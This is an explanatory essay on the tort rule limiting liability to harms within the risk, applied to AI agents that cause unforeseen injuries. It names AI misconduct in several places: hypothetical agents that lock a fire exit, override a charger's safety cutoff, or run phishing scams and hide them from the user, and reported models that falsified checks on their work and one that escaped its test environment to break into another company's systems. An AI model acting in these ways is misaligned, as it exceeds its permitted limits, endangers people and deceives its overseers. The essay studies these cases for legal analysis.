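# The harm-within-the-risk rule and liability for unforeseen AI behavior

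## What the rule says and where it came from

The harm-within-the-risk rule, also called the risk standard, limits liability in American tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Under the rule, a careless actor owes damages only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, even if the carelessness also caused other harms. The rule's best-known text is section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted in 2010. Section 29 limits an actor's liability to "physical harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (wrongful under tort law).

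The drafters illustrate the rule with a hunter who comes in from the field and hands his loaded shotgun to a child as he enters the house. She drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe. Justice Hecht, who retold the illustration for the Iowa Supreme Court in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), explained that handing over the gun was negligent because the child might shoot someone, and nobody was shot. The tort theorist Zipursky points out in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (2009) that an unloaded gun could have broken the toe just as easily. The drafters also ask the reader to assume that the gun was neither too heavy nor too unwieldy for a child of that age. Otherwise, the hunter would have had a second reason to keep it from her, and the broken toe would fall within the risk.

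A negligence claim has five elements, and the child's claim against the hunter fails only on the fourth. The first is duty. Under section 7 of the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes others reasonable care. The second is breach, a failure to take that care, which section 3 judges by weighing the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions. (Judge Learned Hand put a similar idea as a formula in 1947, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution when its burden B is less than the probability of loss P times the size of the loss L.) The third is factual cause, which means that the harm would not have happened without the conduct. The fourth is scope of liability, the Restatement's name for what most courts call proximate cause, and the fifth is the harm itself. Section 6, which Whitfield Law's *New Duty and Causation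 Analysis* reproduces, makes a negligent actor liable for the physical harm the negligence caused, provided it is "within the scope of liability". The hunter owed the child reasonable care and failed to take it, and her toe would not have been hurt without the handover.

Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause*, a set of teaching materials, gives a starker example. A driver is speeding when a boulder falls on the car and injures a passenger. At any other speed the boulder would have missed, so the speeding is a factual cause of the injury. But the risk of falling boulders is not part of what makes speeding careless, so the usual answer is that the driver is not liable for it.

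### Polemis, Palsgraf and Wagon Mound

Judges took a long time to settle on this kind of limit. In 1850 the English judge Baron Pollock thought that nobody should pay for consequences no reasonable person would expect, a remark that Owen, in *Figuring Foreseeability* (2009), cites as an early sign of the modern view. The English Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *In re Polemis* (1921). Dockworkers were using a sling to move cases of benzine between the holds of the ship *Thrasyvoulos* when the sling or its rope knocked a wooden board into the hold. The board struck something and made a spark, which lit petrol vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators set the loss at almost £200,000. They found that a falling board could foreseeably cause some damage to the ship, but that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark.

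The charterers, who were legally responsible for the dockworkers' negligence, lost anyway. Their counsel conceded that a negligent person must pay for damage of an unforeseeable extent, but argued that damage of an unforeseeable type was different. Lord Justice Bankes rejected the distinction. Lord Justice Scrutton held that foresight mattered only in deciding whether the act was negligent. If it was, the defendant had to pay for any damage that was directly traceable to it and not due to independent causes. The rule depended heavily on the word "directly", which the judges did little to define. The case also left open whether a plaintiff could recover if the negligent act had not seemed to threaten them. The court had no need to consider such a claim, because a falling board plainly endangered the ship.

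Helen Palsgraf was such a person. She was waiting on a Long Island Railroad platform when two guards, helping a man aboard a moving train, knocked loose his package, which was about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper. It held fireworks, which exploded when they hit the rails. The shock knocked over some scales many feet away, and they struck her. She won at trial and on the first appeal, but in 1928 the New York Court of Appeals reversed by four votes to three.

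Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* prints Chief Judge Cardozo's opinion in full. Cardozo reasoned that even if the guards had wronged the man with the package, they had not wronged Palsgraf, because nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to someone standing so far away. He wrote that "[t]he risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Negligence, on this view, is always negligence toward somebody, and a plaintiff cannot sue over a wrong done to someone else. Cardozo therefore never reached causation. He assumed, without deciding, that a defendant who *is* negligent toward the plaintiff is liable for every consequence, "however novel or extraordinary", but allowed that the answer might differ when a threat to property ends in bodily injury. The case therefore decided who may sue and left open the question in *Polemis*, which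 was what they may recover for.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, and that anyone a careless act in fact injures may complain. He cited *Polemis* with approval. He still thought liability needed a limit, and he used proximate cause, a line the law draws out of convenience, public policy and "a rough sense of justice". He acknowledged that the line was arbitrary, writing, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." His example was New York's rule on fires, under which a negligent railroad paid the owner of the first house its sparks burned down but owed the neighbor nothing, though it had harmed both.

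Cardozo's view has since prevailed. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *What Is a Tort?*, calls the opinion the most famous in the common law and quotes the torts scholar Mark Geistfeld's estimate that courts in the vast majority of states follow it. Ramakrishnan adds that virtually every legal system, including Germany's and Italy's, would refuse recovery for so improbable an injury. But different reasoning can lead to the same result. In 1939 Warren Seavey argued that *Palsgraf* would have been clearer as a case about the scope of the risk, because the chance of knocking over scales at the far end of the station was not what made jostling the man careless.

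*Wagon Mound No. 1* (1961) addressed a question Cardozo had left open. A ship discharged oil, which spread across the water. Workers on a wharf dropped molten metal, which ignited cotton floating on the oil. The oil then caught fire, and the fire destroyed the wharf. The Privy Council in London, hearing an appeal from New South Wales, held that the wharf's owners could not recover damages, because the fire was unforeseeable. It rejected directness as the test because the judges thought it unjust that a slight act of negligence, threatening only trivial damage, should make someone liable for all its direct results, "however unforeseeable and however grave". After *Wagon Mound*, the damage had to be of a foreseeable kind. Later courts had to work out how to sort damage into kinds, and how far the manner and extent of a harm matter once its kind is foreseeable.

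As Zipursky reads the judgment, the Privy Council was more concerned with whether a person could have foreseen the damage than with whether the damage came from the danger that made the conduct negligent. Joseph Bingham had already sketched an answer to the second question in two 1909 articles, and Leon Green had developed it in a 1927 book. Green compared it with how courts treat a defendant who breaks a safety statute, where the plaintiff must show that the injury is one the statute was meant to prevent. Robert Keeton named it "the risk rule" in 1963. Section 29 comes from this scholarship at least as much as from the cases.

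### Why the drafters dropped the old terms

The Restatement (Third) replaced the phrase "proximate cause" because it misleads juries. Jurors who hear it tend to think that an event has only one cause, the one nearest to the injury in time or space. Hecht accepted this reason.

The previous Restatement had caused a different confusion. Under section 431 of the Restatement (Second), of 1965, negligent conduct was a "legal cause" of harm if it was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm and no rule of law relieved the actor of liability. The first condition looks like a question of fact and the second is a matter of policy, but courts mixed the two. Iowa's judges, for instance, had decided whether conduct was a substantial factor partly by asking how foreseeable the injury was. The drafters of the Restatement (Third) said the phrase was never meant to be used that way. They gave factual cause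 its own section, with a but-for test, and dealt with how far liability should reach separately in section 29.

Zipursky is unconvinced by the new label, "scope of liability". The Restatement (Second) also tried to replace "proximate cause", but its term never caught on. Zipursky grants that the new label is at least candid, but objects that it names the problem without helping to solve it. The label matters less than the standard that section 29 sets out under it.

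### The risk standard and foreseeability

Comment j to section 29 compares the risk standard with the foreseeability test that most courts use. The two should usually agree in a negligence case, because an actor is negligent only for ignoring risks that a reasonable person could have foreseen. A harm that nobody could have foreseen therefore cannot be among the risks that made the conduct negligent. The drafters preferred the risk standard because a bare foreseeability test leaves it uncertain "what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time". Under section 29, a court considers the type of harm as a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen it at the time of the conduct.

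The two tests can still give different results in the hunter's case. It is foreseeable that a child will drop a gun on someone's foot, so a court that asked only about foreseeability could hold the hunter liable, as Zipursky notes. The risk standard is narrower in such a case. A court that asked why the hunter was careless could not hold him liable, because that standard excludes harms that were foreseeable but too ordinary or too slight to have made the conduct wrongful.

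Owen thinks the drafters undervalued foreseeability, because blame presupposes a choice and people can only choose to avoid consequences they can imagine. On this view, foreseeability makes it fair to hold someone responsible at all, however vague the word may be. This explains well why unforeseeable harms should fall outside liability, but it explains less well why a foreseeable harm, like the broken toe, should too.

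Geistfeld argues in *Proximate Cause Untangled* (2021) that courts have used one doctrine to decide two separate questions. Donal Nolan summarizes the argument in a 2022 review for Jotwell. The first question is whether the defendant is liable at all, which depends on the risks foreseeably created at the time of the conduct. Here Geistfeld favors a version of the risk rule. The second is how much the defendant must pay, and the test for that is directness. If a bump causes catastrophic injury to an "eggshell plaintiff", who has an unusually thin skull, the defendant pays in full, although nobody could have foreseen so grave an injury. Geistfeld defends this as even-handed, because a defendant whose victim has an unusually thick skull pays only for the small injury that occurred, even if a much worse one was foreseeable. Capping damages at the foreseeable amount in the thin-skull case would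 favor the defendant in both cases.

On this account, the *Polemis* test still applies, but in a smaller role. Nolan found the point about damages important but doubted Geistfeld's explanation of the liability stage, which assumes that the duty of care extends only to foreseeable risks. Civil-law countries with no separate duty element use versions of the same rule. Nolan suggested looking to breach instead, since if conduct was negligent because it exposed someone to risks x and y, and not because of risk z, it seems logical to limit liability to harm from x and y.

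Zipursky accepts the risk standard but complains that the drafters never justified it. They called it simple, which Zipursky finds implausible compared with foreseeability or directness. They also said that it limits liability by reference to the reasons for imposing liability, and conceded that this sounds a little conclusory. There is a serious argument against the standard. Judge Henry Friendly wrote in the *Kinsman Transit* case (1964) that an actor who ignores a large risk of small damage should also pay when a small risk of greater damage comes about, at least where the damage is of the same general sort and comes from the same forces. Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore go further, arguing that it is fairer for a negligent defendant, like the hunter, to bear the loss than a blameless plaintiff, like the child, even when the harm was outside the risk.

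Zipursky replies that careless conduct is only half of the wrong, because negligence law forbids *injuring someone* by failing to guard against that sort of injury. The hunter had no obligation to guard against dropped guns, so he did the child no legal wrong by breaking the toe, even though he was careless. The argument depends on Cardozo's view of a tort as a wrong to a particular person. Ramakrishnan rejects that view, arguing that a defendant can owe compensation for damage without having wronged the person who suffered it. If Ramakrishnan is right, the risk standard, which is better established than any one justification for it, needs some other support. Nolan's point about breach requires less theory, but it does not answer Hurd and Moore, who could agree that risk z was not the reason for the breach and still ask why that should help a careless defendant.

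### How far courts have adopted section 29

A Restatement section is only persuasive authority until a state's courts adopt it. Iowa adopted section 29 in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, a case about a trampoline that a storm blew into a road. The court worked from a draft to which the American Law Institute had not yet given final approval. According to the Institute's *State Supreme Courts Adopt Restatement Sections*, the Iowa Supreme Court later used the risk standard to decide what a convicted defendant owes in restitution, and struck out a $1,900 award for a study guide.

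Nebraska has been less receptive. Its supreme court adopted the Restatement's approach to duty in 2010 but has kept its own test of proximate cause. According to Steenson's *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (2023), the court found the scope-of-liability standard unclear in *Latzel v. Bartek* (2014), borrowing the phrase "as clear as mud" from an Iowa appeals court. It added that breach and scope of liability often converge, and that the trial court had not assessed the risks in a way that would let it apply the standard. Steenson calls this a rejection, but it is a fairly tentative one, since the court also thought it unnecessary to settle the matter in that case. Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have refused parts of the Restatement (Third) more firmly, but those decisions are about removing foreseeability from duty and should not be counted as rejections of section 29.

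Steenson also reproduces the jury instruction that Iowa suggests. Harm is within the scope of liability if it comes from the same broad kinds of danger against which the defendant should have taken reasonable precautions. Jurors are then to consider whether repeating the conduct would make that type of harm more likely to happen to someone else. The second part works well for the speeding driver, since speeding more often does not make boulders more likely to fall. It works less well for the hunter, because repeatedly handing shotguns to children will eventually cause some broken toes. The jury reaches the Restatement's answer only if it thinks to compare loaded guns with unloaded ones.

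In 2009 Zipursky wrote that courts used foreseeability more often than the risk standard. In a state where courts still do, a plaintiff would argue that the type of harm was foreseeable, and if comment j is right, the result should seldom differ from the one under the risk standard. Section 29 is useful even there because it makes the parties specify which danger they mean.

### Why AI agents are a hard case

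An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal with little or no human supervision. Usually one party, the developer, builds and releases the underlying model, and another, the deployer, puts the agent to use in a particular setting. Neither writes out the agent's steps in advance. The agent chooses them as it goes, often in circumstances nobody tested, so the developer may know that it will sometimes err without knowing what the next error will be.

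The hunter's case is easy because a loaded gun has one obvious danger. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a warehouse's heating and doors, knowing that the agent occasionally misreads its instructions. The agent locks a fire exit to keep the heat in, and a worker who cannot get out is burned. The company expected mistakes, but not this one. Comment j limits the risks that count in a negligence case to foreseeable ones. Whether this injury came from a foreseeable risk depends on whether the risk is described as "the agent will make mistakes", "the agent will mishandle the doors" or "the agent will lock a fire exit to save heat".

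## Naming the risks that made the conduct wrongful

A court must identify the danger that made a defendant's conduct careless before it can decide whether an injury came from that danger. Under section 29, it starts by listing the harms that a reasonable person would have taken precautions against. The Iowa Supreme Court showed how to make this list in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, the trampoline case.

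In the late summer of 2006, James Kaczinski and Michelle Lockwood took apart a trampoline at their home beside a gravel road near Earlham, Iowa. They left the pieces unsecured in their yard, about thirty-eight feet from the road, intending to dispose of them later. A few weeks later, an overnight thunderstorm blew the top of the trampoline onto the road. In the morning, a driver named Charles Thompson swerved to avoid it, and his car went into the ditch and rolled several times.

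The trial judge dismissed Thompson's claim without a trial, reasoning that nobody could have foreseen the trampoline reaching the road, so the couple owed Thompson no duty and had not proximately caused his injuries. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed. On scope of liability, Hecht took a two-step procedure from comment d to section 29. When a defendant asks for dismissal before trial, the judge first identifies the range of risked harms that a jury could treat as reasons for calling the conduct careless. The judge then compares the plaintiff's injury with that range and dismisses the claim only if no reasonable jury could find the injury within it. This favors plaintiffs, because the judge has to count even risks the judge finds unconvincing if a jury could rely on them.

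Hecht sent the case to a jury for two reasons. First, a jury could find that the couple should have known that high winds sometimes occur in Iowa in September and that a gust could carry loose parts the short distance to the road. Second, the couple had been home for several hours after the storm passed, and it had been light for about two and a half hours, yet they had not noticed the trampoline, moved it or warned drivers.

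These are two theories of breach, which differ on what precaution the couple should have taken. If they should have tied the parts down, the risks include a neighbor's broken window as well as a car crash. If they should have checked the road after the storm, a crash is almost the only risk. Thompson's injury falls within the risks under both theories, so the court did not have to choose between them.

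### A warehouse without a speed limiter

In other cases the outcome depends on the theory of breach. Suppose a warehouse company lets an AI agent drive its vehicles and does not fit a speed limiter, which would cost $20,000. Without one, there is a 1% chance that a speeding vehicle will hit someone and cause a $5 million injury, so the expected harm is 0.01 × $5 million, or $50,000. The limiter would remove this risk entirely. Under Hand's formula the company is negligent, because the limiter costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

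Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, points out that Hand compared the cost of a specific untaken precaution with the risk it would have removed, not with the total risk of the activity. If the limiter only cut the chance of a collision from 1% to 0.7%, it would prevent $15,000 in expected harm, and the company could reasonably leave it out.

The list of risks under this theory is short, because the only reason to fit a speed limiter is that fast vehicles are dangerous. It includes a worker being struck in an aisle, and probably a worker being hurt when a speeding vehicle knocks over a rack. It does not include a worker being burned because the agent overrode a charger's safety cutoff and set a battery on fire.

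Factual cause is a separate test, and an injury can result from a listed risk and still fail it. Grady describes a driver speeding through a school zone when a child jumps out from behind a bush, directly in front of the car. Speed limits exist to prevent this injury, but the car would have hit the child even at a reasonable speed, so the speeding did not cause it. A warehouse worker who steps out from behind a rack, too close for even a slow vehicle to stop, loses for the same reason.

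Wrongful conduct can also be a factual cause of an injury that is not on the list, as with the boulder that fell on the speeding car. If a roof panel fell on a worker riding one of the warehouse's fast vehicles, the missing limiter might be a factual cause of the injury, but the company would not be liable on that basis.

Now suppose the plaintiff argues instead that the company should have tested the agent before putting it to work. Proper tests would have cost $75,000 and would have led the company to fix three faults (these numbers are invented too):

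| Fault | Chance of injury | Size of loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Overriding the battery charger | 0.5% | $4 million | $20,000 |
| Blocking an exit | 0.3% | $5 million | $15,000 |
| All three | | | $85,000 |

Skipping the tests was negligent because they cost less than $85,000. No single fault or pair of faults would have justified spending $75,000, so all three were needed to make the company negligent. All three therefore belong on the list of risks, and the worker burned in the battery fire can recover. The roof panel remains off the list because the purpose of testing an AI agent is not to find out whether the roof is sound.

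Factual cause is harder to prove with the longer list. The effect of a speed limiter is a matter of physics, but to show that testing would have helped, the burned worker must prove that the tests would have exposed the fault and that the company would then have fixed it or kept the agent out of service. If the fault was so rare that reasonable tests would have missed it, the failure to test did not cause the fire.

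The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that AI models are so opaque that plaintiffs will often be unable to prove this link. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof required. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular type of accident, and that type of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The list of risks that made the act negligent therefore also serves as evidence of causation. This should help the worker hit by a speeding vehicle. It should help less when someone is hurt by behavior that no tester would have thought to look for, because that accident is not clearly of the type that made skipping the tests negligent.

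### How knowledge lengthens the list

A court lists the risks as of the time of the conduct, so the list depends on what people knew or should have known by then. According to comment d, earlier incidents and other evidence can make a previously unforeseeable risk foreseeable, and so change the scope of liability. Suppose the agent that locked a fire exit to keep the heat in had locked a stockroom for the same reason a month earlier, or the developer's safety report had described this behavior. A jury could then put locked exits on the list. A deployer also makes a new choice each day it leaves the agent running, so an incident in March can affect its liability for an injury in April even if it deployed the agent in January.

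Developers already disclose a good deal about how their models misbehave. Ramakrishnan cites a May 2026 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which companies described models that got around constraints, falsified checks on their work and took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. Since July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it has been hard to call such an escape unforeseeable. A general warning that agents cut corners may not be enough to include a locked fire exit among the risks that made the conduct wrongful, but it weakens the argument that nobody could have expected anything like it.

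Ramakrishnan warns that this gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangers. A company that documents those dangers creates evidence that its model can cause such injuries and that the company knew it. Proof of knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages, which punish a defendant for consciously disregarding a danger. The records may also help the company show that it took care, but Ramakrishnan expects a strong incentive to stay ignorant, particularly because AI developers face less regulation than the makers of cars or chemicals. California and New York do now require large developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The public still relies heavily on developers to find out what their models might do.

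The warning is weaker for routine testing. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated, so a developer does not shorten the list of risks by skipping tests that any reasonable developer would run. Skipping them is itself a breach, and the risks that make it wrongful include the many that those tests are meant to detect. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a similar view of drug companies in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knew *or should have known* was too harmful for anyone to use.

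Even so, a developer can benefit from not knowing about a danger. If it never ran the tests, the plaintiff has to prove what they would have shown, probably with hired experts and limited access to the model. Punitive damages are also less likely against a developer that did not know of the danger. And a duty of reasonable care requires only reasonable tests. Suppose one developer pays for an unusually thorough study and discovers that its agent locks exits in one run out of fifty thousand. It can no longer argue that such behavior was unforeseeable, although a rival that ran only the standard tests still can. Liability therefore discourages exploratory research most, and that is also the research from which the public has most to learn.

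Developers have a different incentive not to disclose a finding, because publishing it may alert people who would otherwise never have sued and makes the risk foreseeable to the deployers who read it. Keeping the finding secret does not remove it from the developer's own list of risks, since a plaintiff who sues can usually obtain internal records.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harmful incidents, or that do not hire independent auditors. Ramakrishnan doubts that these damages would be enough and concludes that regulators should require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

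### When the plaintiff cannot name a precaution

The warehouse plaintiffs could at least say what the company should have done. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, and it hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. The victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented this, and there may be no such precaution. Their losses are financial, so section 29, which covers physical harm, would not apply directly, but an agent that injures someone could present the same difficulty.

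Ramakrishnan would deal with this within negligence law. If a plaintiff showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of breach. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. The proposal draws on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from a type of accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. Behavior that bad suggests that the developer either knew about the problem and released the model anyway or neglected a precaution that would have revealed it. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the chatbot's behavior caused the death.

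Since the jury would never name the missing precaution, the list of risks would have to come from whatever made the behavior a malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers several definitions, and they give different lists. Consider the fire exit again:

- **Behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it.** Knowingly locking workers in would be false imprisonment. That wrong mainly protects liberty, so the burned worker would have to argue that it also exists to protect people from fires.
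- **Behavior that violates clear safety expectations.** People expect a fire exit to open so that they can escape a fire, which puts the worker's burns at the top of the list.
- **Behavior that goes against the developer's own specific intentions.** A developer might forbid an agent to lock doors merely because customers find it annoying, in which case the prohibition tells a court nothing about fires.

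The second of the three definitions is the best for section 29, because a safety expectation already specifies the harm people expect to avoid.

Some scholars would object that negligence suits are useful partly because they make plaintiffs uncover what companies did wrong, and that a malfunction doctrine would give plaintiffs less reason to do so. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unfair to make a plaintiff with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Plaintiffs would also still have reason to investigate, since evidence of bad conduct can increase damages. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

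A harder objection to answer is that a malfunction may not be evidence of negligence at all. Inferring negligence from a malfunction depends on knowing that this type of accident *ordinarily* results from carelessness. Nobody has enough experience with a new kind of AI failure to know that, and if careful developers' models fail in the same way as careless developers' models, the failure is very weak evidence of negligence.

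When an SUV hits a pedestrian, Weil observes, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects them to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether a company followed established safety practices, and not whether it should have built the system at all. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law therefore "has no purchase" on emergent behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent.

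Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be the breach. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game is bound to put others in serious danger. Treating release as the breach makes factual cause easy to prove, because the model could not have hurt anyone without being released. It also produces a very long list of risks, because it includes all the foreseeable risks that together outweighed the benefits of release. But the plaintiff has to show that the risks did outweigh the benefits, which will be difficult if the model is useful to millions of people. Courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their competence to judge them or defer to other branches of government.

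### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes these as uncommon activities that can create large risks even when done carefully. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) considers adding the training and deployment of advanced AI to this category and taking a broad view of foreseeability.

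Strict liability has its own version of the harm-within-the-risk rule. Under section 519(2) of the Restatement (Second), which Grady quotes, it covers only "the kind of harm, the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous." Grady's example is a machine that throws out rocks. Its owner is strictly liable to anyone the rocks hit, but not to a neighbor whose business suffers from the noise. Strict liability does not require an untaken precaution, so factual cause depends only on whether the activity caused the harm. The limits of liability therefore depend mainly on how the danger is described.

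For AI, the limit would depend on why a court or legislature considered the activity abnormally dangerous. In a lawsuit, the judge would decide this, as Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. One possible reason is the risk of catastrophe. The model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and its examples include mass casualties and crippled infrastructure. If catastrophe is the danger, the burned warehouse worker is in the same position as the neighbor who complains about noise, and would have to sue in negligence.

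*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) relies instead on the fact that the creators of AI admit they do not know what it can do. This reason would help the worker, but it would also help almost anyone else an AI system injured. A court cannot compare an injury with a danger nobody can describe, so a limit based on this reason would exclude very little.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, avoids the problem by being narrower. It would make the developer liable if the AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct. The tort would then determine the list of risks, much as it would under Ramakrishnan's first definition of a malfunction.

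Ramakrishnan has several objections to strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common. Developers would also have to pay for the harm their models do without being paid for all the good they do. A developer that is liable whenever a medical chatbot makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis may decide not to offer diagnoses, even if they would save lives overall. Weil would offset this with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse useful requests that carry some risk of liability.

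Another objection to strict liability concerns harms too large for any company to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the first and $5 trillion with the second, and the second is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose that release, because a jury might then find that it had been careful enough.

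These objections are strongest against a single rule for all AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses and harms call for different rules, including negligence, products liability and strict liability. Under that approach, one list of risks could apply to an agent when it drives a forklift and another when the same agent helps someone make a weapon.

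## Deciding whether the harm is of the kind that was risked

After listing the risks that made the conduct careless, a court compares the plaintiff's injury with them. The injury never matches a risk in every detail, because people take precautions against kinds of events, such as a vehicle hitting a worker, and each injury has its own details. Under the usual rule, the kind of harm must match a listed risk, but how it came about and its extent usually need not.

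### Kind, manner and extent

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, covered by a canvas tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent. The lamp fell into the hole and its vapor exploded. The younger boy fell in and was severely burned. Anyone could have foreseen that a child might get burned playing with a lamp, but not that the lamp would explode. The boy won in the House of Lords. Lord Reid reasoned that the accident came from "a known source of danger", and that the unforeseeable way it happened was no defense.

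The Mississippi Supreme Court had applied the same idea in *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949). An employee was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room that had a gas heater with an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire under the heater and ran back to the machine, which exploded and killed the employee. The employer was liable even though nobody could have predicted the rat, because the danger of using gasoline near an open flame is that something may bring the two together.

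*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) gives a later example from New York, *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid that set him alight. The worker sued the contractor for failing to secure the site. The court let a jury decide whether the accident was foreseeable, because the contractor could be liable without having anticipated the "precise manner" in which it happened.

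The extent of the harm matters even less, because of the eggshell rule. In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip. The tissue was already premalignant, the burn set off a cancer, and he died three years later. His employer had to pay for the death because the burn was foreseeable. The court could have called cancer a different kind of harm and made the employer pay only for the burn, so the line between kind and extent also depends on how a court describes the injury.

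*Doughty v Turner* (1964) reached the opposite result from *Hughes*. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten liquid at about 800°C. Everyone knew that this could cause a splash, but no splash hurt anyone. A minute or two later, the heat set off a chemical change in the cover that nobody had known was possible. The liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. Relying on *Hughes*, he argued that hot liquid had burned him just as a splash would have. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it considered the eruption a different danger, not a variant of splashing.

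The two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the risk in *Doughty* was that molten liquid would burn a worker, the plaintiff should have won. If the risk in *Hughes* was that a child would touch a hot lamp, the boy should have lost. This is the level-of-generality problem. A broader description of the risk favors the plaintiff, and the rule does not specify how broad the description should be.

The best way to tell the cases apart is by what people knew. People knew that paraffin lamps are dangerous because paraffin burns, and the explosion was an extreme case of that danger. Nobody knew that the factory's cover could react at all. On this reading, harm from an AI agent that is known to misread instructions, and then misreads one in a new way, resembles the lamp explosion, while harm from an ability nobody knew the agent had is closer to the cover's reaction.

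### Does unpredictability make the harm unforeseeable?

Some scholars doubt that foreseeability can work for AI at all. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) summarizes Yavar Bathaee's argument that AI models find patterns no human could visualize, reach unintuitive solutions and act faster than people can follow. Bathaee asks how a court could expect a "reasonable person" to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot.

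Abungu counts Kowert among the scholars who reason this way, but Kowert is more skeptical. Kowert reports Matthew Scherer's suggestion that a system's learning after its sale could make its behavior too unpredictable for the developer to be liable, but predicts that developers who argue this will probably lose. Under *Derdiarian*, a contractor can be liable without foreseeing the precise manner of an accident, and the same reasoning applies to a developer who did not foresee the precise reaction of its software.

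Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also answers Bathaee's question by changing what people have to foresee. A company that relies on an AI system knows that the system will sometimes be wrong, and usually knows what harm its errors could cause. For example, a system that reads medical scans may miss a tumor, and a self-driving car may crash. The company does not need to foresee which scan the system will misread or on which road the car will crash.

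This argument depends on the system having a narrow job. Herbosch assumes that current AI is limited to specific tasks, and concedes that a more general system could make even the category of harm unpredictable. The assumption is already out of date, since Abungu describes agents that operate websites and desktop programs to carry out whatever multi-step task a user sets. The deployer of a general agent, such as a hospital, can still often foresee the category of harm because it knows what it has put the agent in charge of. Foreseeing it is harder for the developer, who may not know that the hospital is using the agent.

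Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, focuses on alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Experts constantly warn that such failures will happen, but predicting the next one is extremely hard. Lior therefore expects these cases to depend on how generally the risk is described, which the Restatement leaves to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

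Lior gives two reasons for choosing a high level of generality. The first is fairness, because companies know that the problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway. The second is deterrence, because a company that could escape liability by arguing that each failure was new would have little reason to prevent failures in general. Weil takes a similar view of proximate cause and would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general type of risk.

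The fairness argument has some merit, but knowing that something will go wrong is different from knowing what kind of harm people will suffer. The deterrence argument is weaker because liability for a failure can only encourage precautions that would have made that failure less likely, and for some failures the only such precaution may be keeping the system off the market.

### Abungu's argument from design choices

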